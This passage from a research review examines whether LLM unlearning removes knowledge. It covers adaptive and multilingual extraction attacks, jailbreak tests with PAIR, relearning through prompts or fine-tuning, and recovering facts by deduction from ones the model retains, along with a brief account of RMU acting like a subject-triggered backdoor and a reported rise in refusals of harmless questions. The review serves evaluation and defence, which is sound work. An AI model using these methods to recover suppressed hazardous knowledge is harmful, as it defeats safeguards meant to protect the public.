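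Shah and colleagues conclude that WHP suppresses the model's answers but leaves its knowledge intact, while gradient ascent comes closer to real erasure. They reason that a well-connected fact shares weights with many others in the forget set, so training damages those weights repeatedly. But rewording the high-scoring prompts raised correct answers after gradient ascent from 37% to 62%, which conflicts with their claim about gradient ascent because it should be impossible if the facts were gone. Perhaps the model suppresses the facts more strongly when a prompt contains names from the forgotten subject. Before rewording, the model also answered 37% of high-scoring prompts correctly and only 13% of low-scoring ones, which is odd because the overall correlation after gradient ascent is negative.

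They also trained a program to predict which prompts would get a correct answer. Given one prompt that did and one that didn't, their best version ranked the first higher 83.4% of the time. That figure slightly overstates its accuracy, because the data included models that hadn't been unlearned and the program's inputs identified them. It worked less well on a subject it hadn't been fitted to. But a developer could still use such predictions to decide which facts to check first, if they account for the unlearning method. The expected link between connections and leaks held for WHP and reversed for gradient ascent, so cue redundancy doesn't always protect a fact.

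### A standard test and an adaptive one

Developers also need to know how a model responds to someone who keeps trying to recover the removed knowledge. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (November 2026) summarizes a study of this, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft.

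They trained one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on TOFU's 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions about each. They then applied six unlearning methods to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Two of the methods only add material to the prompt. These did badly even on the standard test once the model had to forget 10 authors, so the adaptive test covered only the four that change the weights.

The standard test yields a score called Forget Quality. For each question, it computes a ratio between the probabilities the model gives to a correct answer and to wrong ones. It then checks statistically whether these ratios are distributed differently in the unlearned model and in one that was never taught the facts. The score is the p-value from that comparison, as *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) explains. A Forget Quality of 0.92 therefore means that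 the test found no clear difference, not that the model has forgotten 92% of the facts. A small test can easily miss a difference, since with 40 questions the two distributions can be about 30 percentage points apart at some value before the gap counts as significant at the usual 5% level. *K-Bench* (2026) also criticizes TOFU for using only direct questions and rewarding a model for refusing them even if the information is recoverable in other ways.

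For the adaptive test, a second language model wrote prompts and revised those that failed, and a third judged how much of the reference answer each reply revealed. Gupta and colleagues ran this test only on the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions about two authors. The four methods produced 1,280 replies in total.

| Model | Forget Quality | Replies judged to leak |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
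| Negative preference optimization | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO, a simpler variant | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also rewards plausible false answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

By this measure, the unlearned models leaked almost as much as the original. But the judge counts any reply it scores above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 as a leak, and it agreed with a human on only seven of ten replies. Two of the three disagreements were false positives. In one, a model had invented professions for an author's parents, and the judge scored that reply 0.739.

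A never-taught model would also invent such details, so the judge would probably wrongly count some of its replies as leaks too. Gupta and colleagues compared their models with a never-taught model in the standard test but report no such comparison for the adaptive test. If the judge counted none of the never-taught model's replies as leaks, negative preference optimization would have left 72.8/87.5 = 83% of the original leakage. If it counted 60% of them, the share would be (72.8 − 60)/(87.5 − 60) = 47%. Either result would be a serious failure, but the two differ greatly.

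The paper's main example shows why it matters whether a prompt evokes an answer or supplies it. A model with a Forget Quality of 0.999 correctly gave an author's birthplace as Kuwait City, but his surname is Al-Kuwaiti, so a model never taught about him might well have guessed the same. Another reply, which said in the exact words of the reference answer that he had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, is much better evidence. Nothing in his name suggests the prize, so the prompt must have evoked that answer.

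Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them directly, without revising any that failed. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. For this test they identified leaks by how much a reply's wording overlapped with the reference answer, so the figure isn't comparable with those in the table. This measure could also miss a correct answer written in another script, which may be why Arabic, Hindi and Japanese all scored zero.

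A prompt that caused strong leakage under one unlearning method didn't necessarily cause as much under another. The correlation in leakage scores between pairs of methods ranged from −0.02 to 0.29. As with the Harry Potter facts, which answers leak most seems to depend partly on the unlearning method.

### Suppression triggered by context

If an unlearned model suppresses knowledge when it recognizes a subject, mentioning that subject should also disrupt answers to unrelated questions. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found this in *RA²*. When asked which pigment makes plants green, a model unlearned with RMU correctly answered "chlorophyll". It produced gibberish when the same question followed an introduction about a biological safety review, which included terms such as "biosecurity".

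They added material related to the forgotten subject to harmless questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and measured the effect. RMU-LAT is RMU with extra training against attacks, and RA² is their own method. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Added material | RMU | RMU-LAT | RA² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 | 57.5 | 56.6 |
| Related content within the question | 51.5 | 46.5 | 55.7 |
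| A hazardous-sounding cue before the question | 50.0 | 42.2 | 56.2 |
| A WMDP question before the question | 29.4 | 24.6 | 43.0 |

When a WMDP question came first in the prompt, the RMU model scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Part of this drop may come from the extra question, which could distract any model. But RA² models scored 43.0% with the same material, so the difference of nearly 14 points between the two must come from the unlearning method.

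RMU's design may explain this. It disturbs the activations for hazardous text, and when the introduction contains words typical of such text, attention heads in later layers can carry the disturbance over to the harmless question. WMDP questions contain many words of this kind, so a model trained with RMU could score low on them by reacting to the subject, even if the facts have not been removed. Shone and Dunlap likewise describe the unlearning that generalizes best as working through "backdoor"-like mechanisms. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off, and here the trigger would be text about cybersecurity.

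RA² replaces RMU's random vector with targets taken from harmless text. Its forget loss is

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of Σ a_j (1 − cos(activation, r_j))

where each r_j is a typical activation from the retain set, the weights a_j favor those closest to the current activation, and cos is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The disturbed activation therefore ends up somewhere that later layers can process. This protects harmless questions, but the redirection may still depend on recognizing the subject, so better scores here don't show that Ling and colleagues removed the hazardous facts more thoroughly.

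This kind of suppression can reverse the effect of redundant cues. In the five-cue example, more cues made the right answer more likely. If the same cues also mark the subject as forbidden, adding them can make the right answer less likely, as the added names did after gradient ascent. An evaluator who fills a prompt with terms from the forgotten field might then mistake a poor removal for a good one.

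### Forgetting that spreads to new questions

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that unlearning can affect much more than the training examples. This bears on premise 3 of the argument from redundant cues, that a removal affects only some of the routes to an answer. They took 200 harmful requests, unlearned the answers to half of them and tested the models on the other half. The table shows the percentage of these unseen requests that drew harmful answers. The "fixed" columns give the average across ten published jailbreaks, and the "adaptive" columns are for PAIR, an automated attack that revises its prompts.

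| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive | Mistral-7B, fixed | Mistral-7B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.8 | 80 | 74.2 | 73 |
| Refusal training | 54.3 | 69 | 27.3 | 65 |
| RMU | 0.5 | 9 | 14.6 | 52 |
| Circuit Breaker | 3.9 | 7 | 7.4 | 19 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8 | 15 | 1.7 | 26 |

Circuit Breaker pushes the activations for harmful answers away from their original direction. Safe Unlearning combines negative preference optimization with training to refuse. With only 100 examples, both blocked nearly all the fixed jailbreaks on new subjects, but the adaptive attack still worked fairly often on Mistral-7B.

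Zhang and colleagues attribute this to similarities among harmful answers. The model's activations for harmful answers form a cluster separate from those for harmless ones, and many harmful answers share steps and phrases. If harmful answers depend on common features, those features are a shared channel, so training on some of the answers disrupts the rest. This counts against premise 3.

Safe Unlearning may have generalized partly by changing the model's style of response. Even stock openings such as "Here's a plan" became extremely improbable after harmful requests, while the model was as likely as before to begin an answer about Japanese business etiquette with "Here". The specific content of unseen harmful answers also became far less probable. But these tests show only what a model will write after a harmful request, not whether it would still identify the same facts in a multiple-choice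 question. After Safe Unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B also refused 29.6% of a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, up from 4.0%, as one would expect if it were reacting to how a request sounds.

This result may be compatible with form-dependent bias, because in both cases what the model forgot seems to follow the form of the answer more closely than its content. When Ye and colleagues tested the same fact in a different format, much of the forgetting disappeared. When Zhang and colleagues changed the subject but asked for the same kind of answer, the forgetting spread to the new subject.

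Zhang and colleagues describe an exception for dispersed knowledge. Instructions for a well-defined task have a limited number of steps, and unlearning can make those steps improbable. But when a request asks for a persuasive article defending a false claim about history, a model can make up supporting arguments in countless ways. Many of the adaptive attack's successes involved requests of this kind. The argument from redundant cues applies most clearly here, because blocking some of the material still leaves plenty that the model can use.

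Unlearning can also damage harmless knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues asked 100 harmless questions on subjects close to the forgotten ones, the models still gave useful answers to 97% in one case and 99% in the other. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) instead generated questions designed to find harmless knowledge that unlearning had damaged. In up to 98.7% of their test cases, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to questions the original model could answer. Because they were searching for failures, this figure doesn't measure how much harmless knowledge the models lost overall, but it shows that a small set of ordinary questions can miss serious damage.

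### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Even if unlearning leaves no knowledge for a prompt to draw out, a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The model can then learn it again through in-context learning, which requires no change to its weights. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that this limits what any unlearning method can achieve.

Their example uses six basic features of animals: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger so that the model can't reason about tigers. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognize zebras, and it keeps the concept of a cat. A user can therefore restore the missing concept by defining a tiger in the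 prompt as a big, striped cat. If the developer also removed "striped", the model could no longer recognize zebras.

Shumailov and colleagues express the claim as

M(X) ≈ M'(prompt + X)

where X is a question about the removed concept, M the original model and M' the unlearned one. With the right definition in its prompt, the unlearned model answers about as well as the original did. The same applies to a never-taught model, so a model can match the usual standard for perfect unlearning and still do what its developer wanted to prevent.

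The argument is purely theoretical, and its strength depends on how much the user must already know. The definition of a tiger is short, and a model can infer more from it. If the model knows that cats eat meat and that stripes are hard to see in long grass, it can work out that a tiger probably hunts from cover, which the user may not have known. The code to the lighthouse door, by contrast, is a random four-digit number. It carries log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits of information, and nothing else the model knows narrows it down. Only someone who already has the code can supply it, and the model can't tell that person anything new about it.

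Most hazardous subjects probably fall in between. Some parts follow from general science, so a model may be able to reconstruct them from a short definition. Other parts are details that people discovered by trial and error, which the user would have to supply. Unlearning should therefore hinder beginners, who stand to gain most from a model's help, more than experts.

A user can supply knowledge without understanding it, by pasting in a technical document or letting the model search for one. Deep Ignorance found that models trained without dangerous texts could still use dangerous facts when the prompt contained them. Unlearning then protects against misuse only to the extent that the right document is hard to find.

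Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect filters to be imperfect, because whether a passage is harmful can depend on its context, and it is hard to foresee what a model could infer from harmless facts. A developer could instead teach the model that certain knowledge is off limits, but that requires anticipating each misuse. The person asking can also learn from a refusal which of their ideas are worth pursuing.

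## Facts that can be deduced from facts the model still knows

A user doesn't need to supply missing knowledge if the model still has other facts that imply it. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give an example from an invented family. A developer removes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but the model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Anyone who gets those two facts out of the model can put them together. (In a real family Wyatt might be Camila's stepson, but the rules for the invented families leave that out.)

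### Deductive closure and deep unlearning

Let K be the set of facts a model knows and R a set of rules, such as the rule that a husband's child is also his wife's. The deductive closure of K, written Ω(K, R), contains K and everything that follows from it, however many times one has to apply the rules. Suppose an unlearning method removes a set of facts U in order to get rid of a target fact f. Wu and colleagues call this deep unlearning if

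f ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

which means that f no longer follows from the facts that remain. If the method removes f but leaves it deducible, they call the unlearning superficial.

This standard is stricter than comparing the model with one that was never taught the fact about Camila and Wyatt, since that model could still deduce it if its training data included the other two facts. The stricter standard makes sense for a dangerous fact, because it matters little to a user whether the model recalls the fact or only helps to deduce it.

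### Supporting paths and minimum cuts

To stop the deduction, a developer has to break every supporting path to the target, and removing any one fact on a path breaks it. If a target has k supporting paths that share no fact, each removal breaks at most one path, so the developer needs at least k removals besides the target. If all k paths share a fact, removing that fact is enough. The first case is a version of separate routes, and the second is a version of a shared channel.

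Suppose Wyatt also has a sister, Nora, and the model knows these five facts with different degrees of confidence:

| | Fact | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camila's husband is Xavier | 0.9 |
| 2 | Nora's mother is Camila | 0.8 |
| 3 | Wyatt's father is Xavier | 0.6 |
| 4 | Nora's father is Xavier | 0.9 |
| 5 | Wyatt's sister is Nora | 0.5 |

Facts 1 and 3 together imply that Wyatt is Camila's child, and so do facts 2 and 5. These two paths have no facts in common, so the developer must remove at least two facts. Removing facts 1 and 5 breaks both paths, but the other three facts still imply that Wyatt is Camila's child, because Wyatt and Nora have the same father and Nora's mother is Camila. Only two pairs of removals prevent the deduction: facts 1 and 2, which connect Camila to the other family members, and facts 3 and 5, which connect Wyatt to them.

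A minimum cut is the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path. If each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, facts 1 and 2 total 1.7 and facts 3 and 5 total 1.1, so the minimum cut is facts 3 and 5. The example has four supporting paths, but two removals are enough because the paths overlap. When every path is a chain of links like these, the smallest number of removals equals the largest number of paths that share no link, by a standard theorem. Simply counting paths can therefore make a fact look much more redundant than it is.

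### A test on invented families

Wu and colleagues built a test about 100 fictional people. It contains 400 facts about family relationships, 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules for deducing one family relationship from others. They trained four models on these facts. They then picked 55 family facts, five for each of 11 relationships, and made each model unlearn them one at a time.

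Their measure of success starts from minimal deep unlearning sets. A set of removals is minimal if it blocks the deduction but would no longer do so if the developer put any of its facts back. A target can have many such sets, and the method gets credit for the one it comes closest to removing in full:

recall = largest share of any minimal set that the method removed

accuracy = share of the facts outside that set that the model still knows

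Finding the best match exactly can be NP-hard, meaning no known procedure does it quickly in every case. Wu and colleagues instead generated minimal sets at random, which produced between 6 and 17 different sets for more than half the facts.

They varied how strongly each method acted and recorded the accuracy once recall reached 0.8. The methods were gradient ascent, negative preference optimization, WHP and task vectors. The task vectors method trains the model further on the target, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights.

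| Model | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimization | Task vectors | WHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any model. Even the best result, 0.77, means that the model lost roughly 160 of its 700 facts for the sake of one. And a recall of 0.8 is a generous pass mark. A method that really blocks the deduction must have removed some minimal set completely, which gives a recall of 1, so at 0.8 the target usually still follows from what the model knows. (The random search can miss the best-matching set, so true recall may be somewhat higher than the measured figure.)

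Superficial unlearning was much easier, as gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much loss of accuracy. Deep unlearning reduces accuracy more, partly because a single target can require more than ten removals and partly because the methods remove the wrong facts. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the two Llama models, the models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. The damage stayed near the target, as a developer would want, but it affected harmless relationships as well as those that supported the target.

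All the methods except WHP did better on the two larger models. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models capture the relations between facts better, so forgetting one fact also weakens the facts that imply it. If so, the connections that let a user deduce a removed fact also help the removal spread to related facts. But four models are too few to establish a trend, and even the larger two had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

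### Facts that a model only half knows

Wu and colleagues treat each fact as known or forgotten and each rule as certain. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, drop both assumptions. They used real facts from YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million facts built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and chose 200 targets that each of two models knew. After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the possible answers, and measured its uncertainty in bits. A model that assigns 90% probability to "yes" and 10% to "no" has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. They counted a fact as known if "yes" was the most likely answer and the uncertainty was at most 1 bit. They collected all the known facts on chains of up to three steps linking the two things the target connects, and gave them to a second, stronger language model, which rated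 from 0 to 5 how well they supported the target. The score for a removal is the relative fall in this rating, so 1 means that the target can no longer be inferred and 0 means that the rating has not changed.

In one case, the target fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised the model's uncertainty about this from 0.25 to 1.13 bits, so it no longer counted as known. But two related facts still counted as known: that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties (0.51 bits) and that this company owns Brookfield Place (0.44 bits). The second model inferred the target from those two facts. This is a good guess rather than a strict deduction, because a firm that works for a property company may not have designed all its buildings. Most real-world inference is like this, and a fixed list of rules would miss it.

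Removals usually looked less successful when the supporting facts were counted. Wei and colleagues compared their score, which includes those facts, with one based only on the target, for 40 combinations of model, method and training format. Their score was at least 20% lower in most combinations and over 30% lower in more than half. Low starting scores inflate some of these percentages, since a drop from 0.027 to 0.007 counts as 74%. The effect is clearest where the removal had seemed to work. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, a method that combines gradient ascent on the targets with ordinary training on other facts scored 0.70 on the target alone and 0.53 with the supporting facts included.

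The gap nearly closed in some cases, but only because the model had lost so much other knowledge. The same method, trained on questions instead of sentences, scored 0.96 and 0.90 with a Llama 3 model. That model gave the same answer as before on only 17.5% of nearby facts that did not support the targets.

When Wei and colleagues counted only facts the model was surer of, the unlearning looked more effective, so the less certain facts must also have helped the second model infer the targets. A developer who lowers a model's confidence in a supporting fact without removing it may therefore achieve little.

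Wei and colleagues compared the second model's ratings with those of three doctoral students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation. When they disagreed, the students had often missed a path among 50 to 100 facts, and the model had sometimes missed an inference with several steps. Because another model does the reasoning, the score shows what someone could infer from the unlearned model's answers, not whether the unlearned model would make the inference itself.

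### Cutting the paths

A developer who knows the supporting paths can try to remove them too. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, do this with facts from the Harry Potter novels. For example, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings follows from their having the same parents.

Their method first searches for paths by prompting the model for facts about the first person in the target, then about each person or thing in the answers, until it reaches the second person. The model's answers don't include everything it has learned, so the method also looks for names in the activations of the middle layers, using a tool called the Jacobian lens that translates activations into words. Adding this second search raised the share of targets with at least one valid path from 76% to 93% in Gemma4-31B and from 91% to 96% in Qwen3.5-27B. Next, another language model discards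 paths that connect the two people without supporting the target. For instance, the fact that two characters attend the same school doesn't show that they are siblings. Finally, the method computes a minimum cut, weighting each fact by the model's confidence in it.

#### Three settings compared

For each model, Wang and colleagues chose as targets the 100 facts it knew that had the most supporting paths. They compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus every supporting fact the search had found (616 facts in total for Qwen and 639 for Gemma), and the targets plus only the minimum cut (236 for Qwen and 232 for Gemma).

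In a run over 200 targets, the search found an average of 20 valid paths per target in Qwen. But the minimum cuts for the 100 main targets added only 136 facts in total, or about 1.4 per target. Some individual cuts are probably larger than this average suggests, because one fact can be part of the cuts for several targets. Even so, most of the paths must run through a few common facts, so the targets are much less redundant than the number of paths implies.

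To score a removal, Wang and colleagues used paths from a separate map of 4,122 relationships, which other models had extracted from the books. This way, paths that the search had missed counted against it. For each path P,

confidence(P) = lowest confidence in any fact on the path

score(P) = 1 if the model now gets any fact on the path wrong, and otherwise the relative fall in confidence(P)

They averaged the scores over each target's paths and then over the targets. They also measured how often the models still gave the same answer as before about nearby facts outside the supporting paths, and how well the models solved a set of reasoning problems. The table gives averages over five unlearning methods.

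| Model and forget set | Forgetting score | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before unlearning | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen, targets only | 0.76 | 89% | 89% |
| Qwen, all supporting facts | 0.95 | 67% | 88% |
| Qwen, minimum cut | 0.92 | 79% | 89% |
| Gemma, before unlearning | 0 | 100% | 81% |
| Gemma, targets only | 0.41 | 92% | 76% |
| Gemma, all supporting facts | 0.80 | 39% | 29% |
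| Gemma, minimum cut | 0.63 | 90% | 70% |

On Qwen, the minimum cut caused nearly as much forgetting as removing every supporting fact, and it damaged nearby facts less. The best trade-off came from negative preference optimization with a retain set, where the cut raised the forgetting score from 0.56 to 0.88 while the share of unchanged nearby answers fell only from 95% to 89%.

Removing all the supporting facts could severely damage Gemma. After gradient ascent or negative preference optimization with no retain set, it gave none of its earlier answers on nearby facts and solved none of the reasoning problems. Its perfect forgetting score of 1.000 in these two cases means very little, because wrong answers count as forgetting and a model that gets everything wrong scores perfectly. The two resulting Gemma models still scored 73% or 74% on MMLU, down from 76%. Wang and colleagues scored MMLU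 by comparing the model's probabilities for the possible answers, so the collapse may be partly in how the models responded rather than in what they knew.

The minimum cut solved only part of the problem on Gemma. With gradient ascent, the share of unchanged nearby answers returned to 91% and the reasoning score to 70%, but the forgetting score was just 0.69. The comparison on Gemma is also uneven, because Wang and colleagues stopped training earlier if the model had lost too much harmless knowledge. As a result, gradient ascent made two passes over the targets alone but only one over the larger forget sets. Every setting on Qwen had five passes, so the Qwen results are better for judging the effect of the choice of facts.

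Some of the minimum cut's improvement over target-only unlearning on Qwen came from the larger amount of training material. When Wang and colleagues expanded the target-only forget set to 236 examples, the average forgetting score rose from 0.76 to 0.84, just over half of the difference between the two approaches. With all five methods, the cut still did better but also did more damage to nearby facts.

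#### Forgetting that spreads to supporting facts

Unlearning only the targets scored as high as 0.76 on Qwen, which is surprising because the forget set contained none of the supporting facts. General damage is too small to explain this. If unlearning changed 11% of answers at random, as it did for nearby facts, it would break about 21% of two-fact paths and 30% of three-fact paths. So the forgetting seems to have spread from the targets to the facts that support them, perhaps because both involve the same names. This counts against premise 3 of the argument from redundant cues, which requires a removal to leave some routes untouched.

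The spread depended on how the developer trained the model. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen with LoRA, a kind of training that takes less computing power, leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts a small number of added ones. With targets alone, no method scored above 0.11. Three of the five had negative scores, which means the model's confidence in the remaining paths grew enough to outweigh any that were broken. Adding the minimum cut helped every method, but by very different amounts. Gradient ascent rose to 0.79, while negative preference optimization with a retain set rose only to −0.05.

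#### Broken paths and blocked deductions

A high forgetting score doesn't guarantee deep unlearning, because the score averages over paths and a deduction needs only one. A target with 19 of its 20 paths broken scores 0.95, even though anyone can still deduce it through the remaining path. The more paths a target has, the less each surviving one affects the score, so the score can hide the failure that redundancy would cause.

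The formula can also overestimate how likely a deduction is to be right, because it sets a path's confidence to that of the fact the model is least sure of, while the deduction requires every fact on the path to be right. If a model is 80% sure of each of three facts and its errors are independent, the formula gives the path a confidence of 0.8, but all three facts are right 51% of the time.

#### More targets, lower scores

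Wang and colleagues also varied the number of targets on Qwen, using the minimum cut each time. The average forgetting score was 0.99 with 50 targets, 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. The score for gradient ascent fell only from 0.99 to 0.84, while the score for SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimization, fell from 1.00 to 0.49. If the first 100 targets kept their score of 0.92 in the 200-target test, the second 100 averaged about 0.54.

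The experiment can't isolate the effect of redundancy, so this decline doesn't show that redundancy made the removal fail. Wang and colleagues ranked the facts by their number of supporting paths and targeted the top 50, 100 or 200. Each larger set therefore added facts with no more paths than those already included, and usually fewer. If redundancy alone made facts hard to remove, the average score should have gone up.

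At the same time, the model had four times as many targets to forget, along with their cuts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search also found a smaller share of the paths for the added targets, which left more paths uncut. The averaging also penalizes targets with few paths more heavily. If one path survives intact, a target with 20 paths loses 0.05, while a target with two loses 0.5. Separating these effects would require fixing the number of targets and controlling the number of paths that share no fact.

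### Removed facts as steps in an argument

Deep unlearning treats the removed fact as a conclusion that can be deduced from other facts, but the removed fact can also be a premise. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of Louis Joseph, a citizen of France, in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. After a removal targets his citizenship, they ask the model which continent his country of citizenship is on. To work out the answer, the model has to use the removed fact without stating it. A correct answer therefore suggests that the model still knows the fact, although "Europe" is also a fair guess for someone named Louis Joseph.

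This is the first of six forms of reasoning in their benchmark, a chain in which one fact leads to the next. The second applies a general rule to a case. For example, Harry Potter is a Seeker and Seekers catch the Snitch, so Harry's job in a match is to catch the Snitch. The third replaces a name with another name for the same thing. The fourth finds what two things have in common, such as that Hedwig and Pigwidgeon are both owls. The fifth rules out alternatives until one is left. The sixth reasons backward from a consequence that doesn't hold. If every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and someone doesn't, that person isn't his student.

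Qian and colleagues made 500 questions of each form from facts in Wikidata, and a smaller set from the Harry Potter books. They measured forgetting as

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

so 100% means that the model gets every question wrong, and a negative value means that it does better than before. They tested six methods on three models. The table shows four of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. Attention shifting trains the model to pay less attention to the important words in the forget set.

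| Form of question | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimization | RMU | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 72.0 | 71.9 | 22.0 | 5.8 |
| Chain | 82.8 | 60.6 | 33.0 | −16.3 |
| Rule and case | 76.7 | 63.0 | 6.8 | −54.8 |
| Another name | 69.1 | 59.9 | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| Common feature | 74.7 | 44.3 | 87.9 | 72.5 |
| Ruling out | 33.3 | 31.4 | 81.3 | 71.0 |
| Backward | 88.6 | 26.8 | 10.6 | −43.9 |

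The hardest form to forget varied by method. Questions that rule out alternatives exposed the most knowledge after gradient ascent but very little after RMU. Qian and colleagues conclude that earlier tests, which relied on direct questions and chains, can greatly overestimate unlearning. This is true for some methods, such as negative preference optimization, which looks successful on direct questions but much less so on the last three forms.

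In 45 of 108 comparisons across all six methods and three models, the models forgot the answers to multi-step questions more thoroughly than the answers to direct ones. With gradient ascent on Qwen3-14B, forget quality was 29.3% for direct questions and 84.0% for backward ones. One likely reason is that small losses compound over the steps of an argument, as they do in a long task. When every step is necessary, each additional fact is another point where the model can fail. Additional facts make knowledge harder to remove only if they offer another way to reach the answer.

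The scores for some forms may be poor measures of memory. The backward question about Dumbledore's students contains everything needed to answer it, so someone who had never heard of Dumbledore could get it right. The same is true of any question that lists all the alternatives and rules out all but one. Qian and colleagues didn't test a model that was never taught the facts, so they couldn't show how much of the accuracy came from the questions themselves. The negative scores point to the same problem. After attention shifting, Llama's accuracy on rule-and-case questions rose by 55% of its original value. Unlearning is very unlikely to have taught the model new facts, so it must have changed how the model responds to that kind of question.

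Qian and colleagues also tried several ways of recovering the lost answers. All of them worked to some extent on most models, often better on multi-step questions than on direct ones. No single unlearning method made models forget thoroughly and resist recovery while leaving their reasoning intact.

### The cost in harmless knowledge

Deep unlearning removes harmless facts on purpose. For example, a developer would remove the fact that Arthur Weasley is Ron's father only because of what it implies. This loss adds to the accidental damage that ordinary unlearning does.

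The accidental damage is already considerable. Besides the search for damaged knowledge described in the previous section, Ko and colleagues ran a simpler test that doesn't seek out a particular model's failures. They took keywords from the forget sets, wrote harmless questions about them, and discarded any that could be answered from the forget set. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 typically means an incomplete or unintelligible reply. None of the original models' answers got a 1.

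| Method | Related questions rated 1 after unlearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs | 75.2% | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 |
| Gradient ascent with random answers | 38.5% | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| Negative preference optimization with a retain set | 31.7% | 53.5 → 53.6 |

The MMLU scores barely changed, but after RMU, for example, the model couldn't give a coherent answer about how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine. RMU used a different base model and forget set from the other three methods, so its figures aren't directly comparable with theirs.

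The damage was also hard to repair. When Ko and colleagues trained one unlearned model to answer the damaged questions again, its answers improved, but harmful answers came back in 10% of cases with one form of training and 90% with another. They then added the damaged questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. In each of three rounds, the model stopped giving harmful answers, but a new search found new gaps. This suggests that the harmful and harmless answers depend on some of the same weights. But the forget set was only 50 harmful exchanges, and retraining may have restored the model's tendency to answer harmful questions rather than facts it had lost.

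A minimum cut limits how much knowledge is deliberately removed, but it depends on giving each fact a sensible weight. Wang and colleagues weight each fact by the model's confidence in it, which protects high-confidence facts but not necessarily the ones most useful to users. For example, a model may have low confidence in an uncommon drug interaction that a pharmacist urgently needs to know about. That fact would get a low weight, so the cut would be more likely to remove it.

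Ko and colleagues used hazardous material, but they measured the loss of harmless knowledge, not whether anyone could deduce what the models had forgotten. The other four studies used invented families, novels and encyclopedia entries, so their findings apply to hazardous expertise only by inference. Family relationships are unusually easy to deduce because nearly every one has an inverse and can be confirmed through several relatives. Wang and colleagues also chose the facts with the most supporting paths. The parts of hazardous expertise that people discovered by trial and error may have no supporting path, and practical skills don't break down into facts about two named things.

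When hazardous knowledge can be deduced from other facts the model knows, a developer would have to identify those facts before they could block the deduction. In the Harry Potter experiment, the researchers could map the relationships from seven books. To make a comparable map for a dangerous subject, experts would have to list the harmless facts that lead to each harmful one, and that list would itself be hazardous.

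## Relearning after unlearning and what it shows

Prompts and deductions leave a model's weights unchanged, but further training changes them. Anyone can train a model whose weights are public, and some companies let customers train their models through an online service. Removed knowledge often returns after a little further training, which researchers call relearning. Relearning can have more than one cause, though many researchers treat it as evidence that the unlearning only hid the knowledge.

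### Three explanations

Suppose a developer removes the color of Orrin's lighthouse, and the model answers "green" again after some further training. There are three possible explanations:

1. The unlearning suppressed the fact without damaging it, and the further training removed whatever was blocking it.
2. The unlearning destroyed the encoding that the model normally used, but a backup survived, too weak or too poorly connected to produce the answer. The further training strengthened the backup, perhaps in the way that pruned concepts reappear in neurons with similar meanings.
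3. The training text stated the fact or gave the model the means to infer it.

A model that was never taught the color can help show whether the unlearned model still had some knowledge of it or learned it from the further training text. If the never-taught model gets the same further training and still doesn't know the color, the text can't have supplied the answer by itself.

| Explanation | Never-taught model after the same training | Removed facts that the text neither states nor implies |
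|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Still doesn't know the fact | Return, often many at once |
| Backup encoding | Still doesn't know the fact | Return if they have a backup |
| New information | Learns the fact about as well | Don't return |

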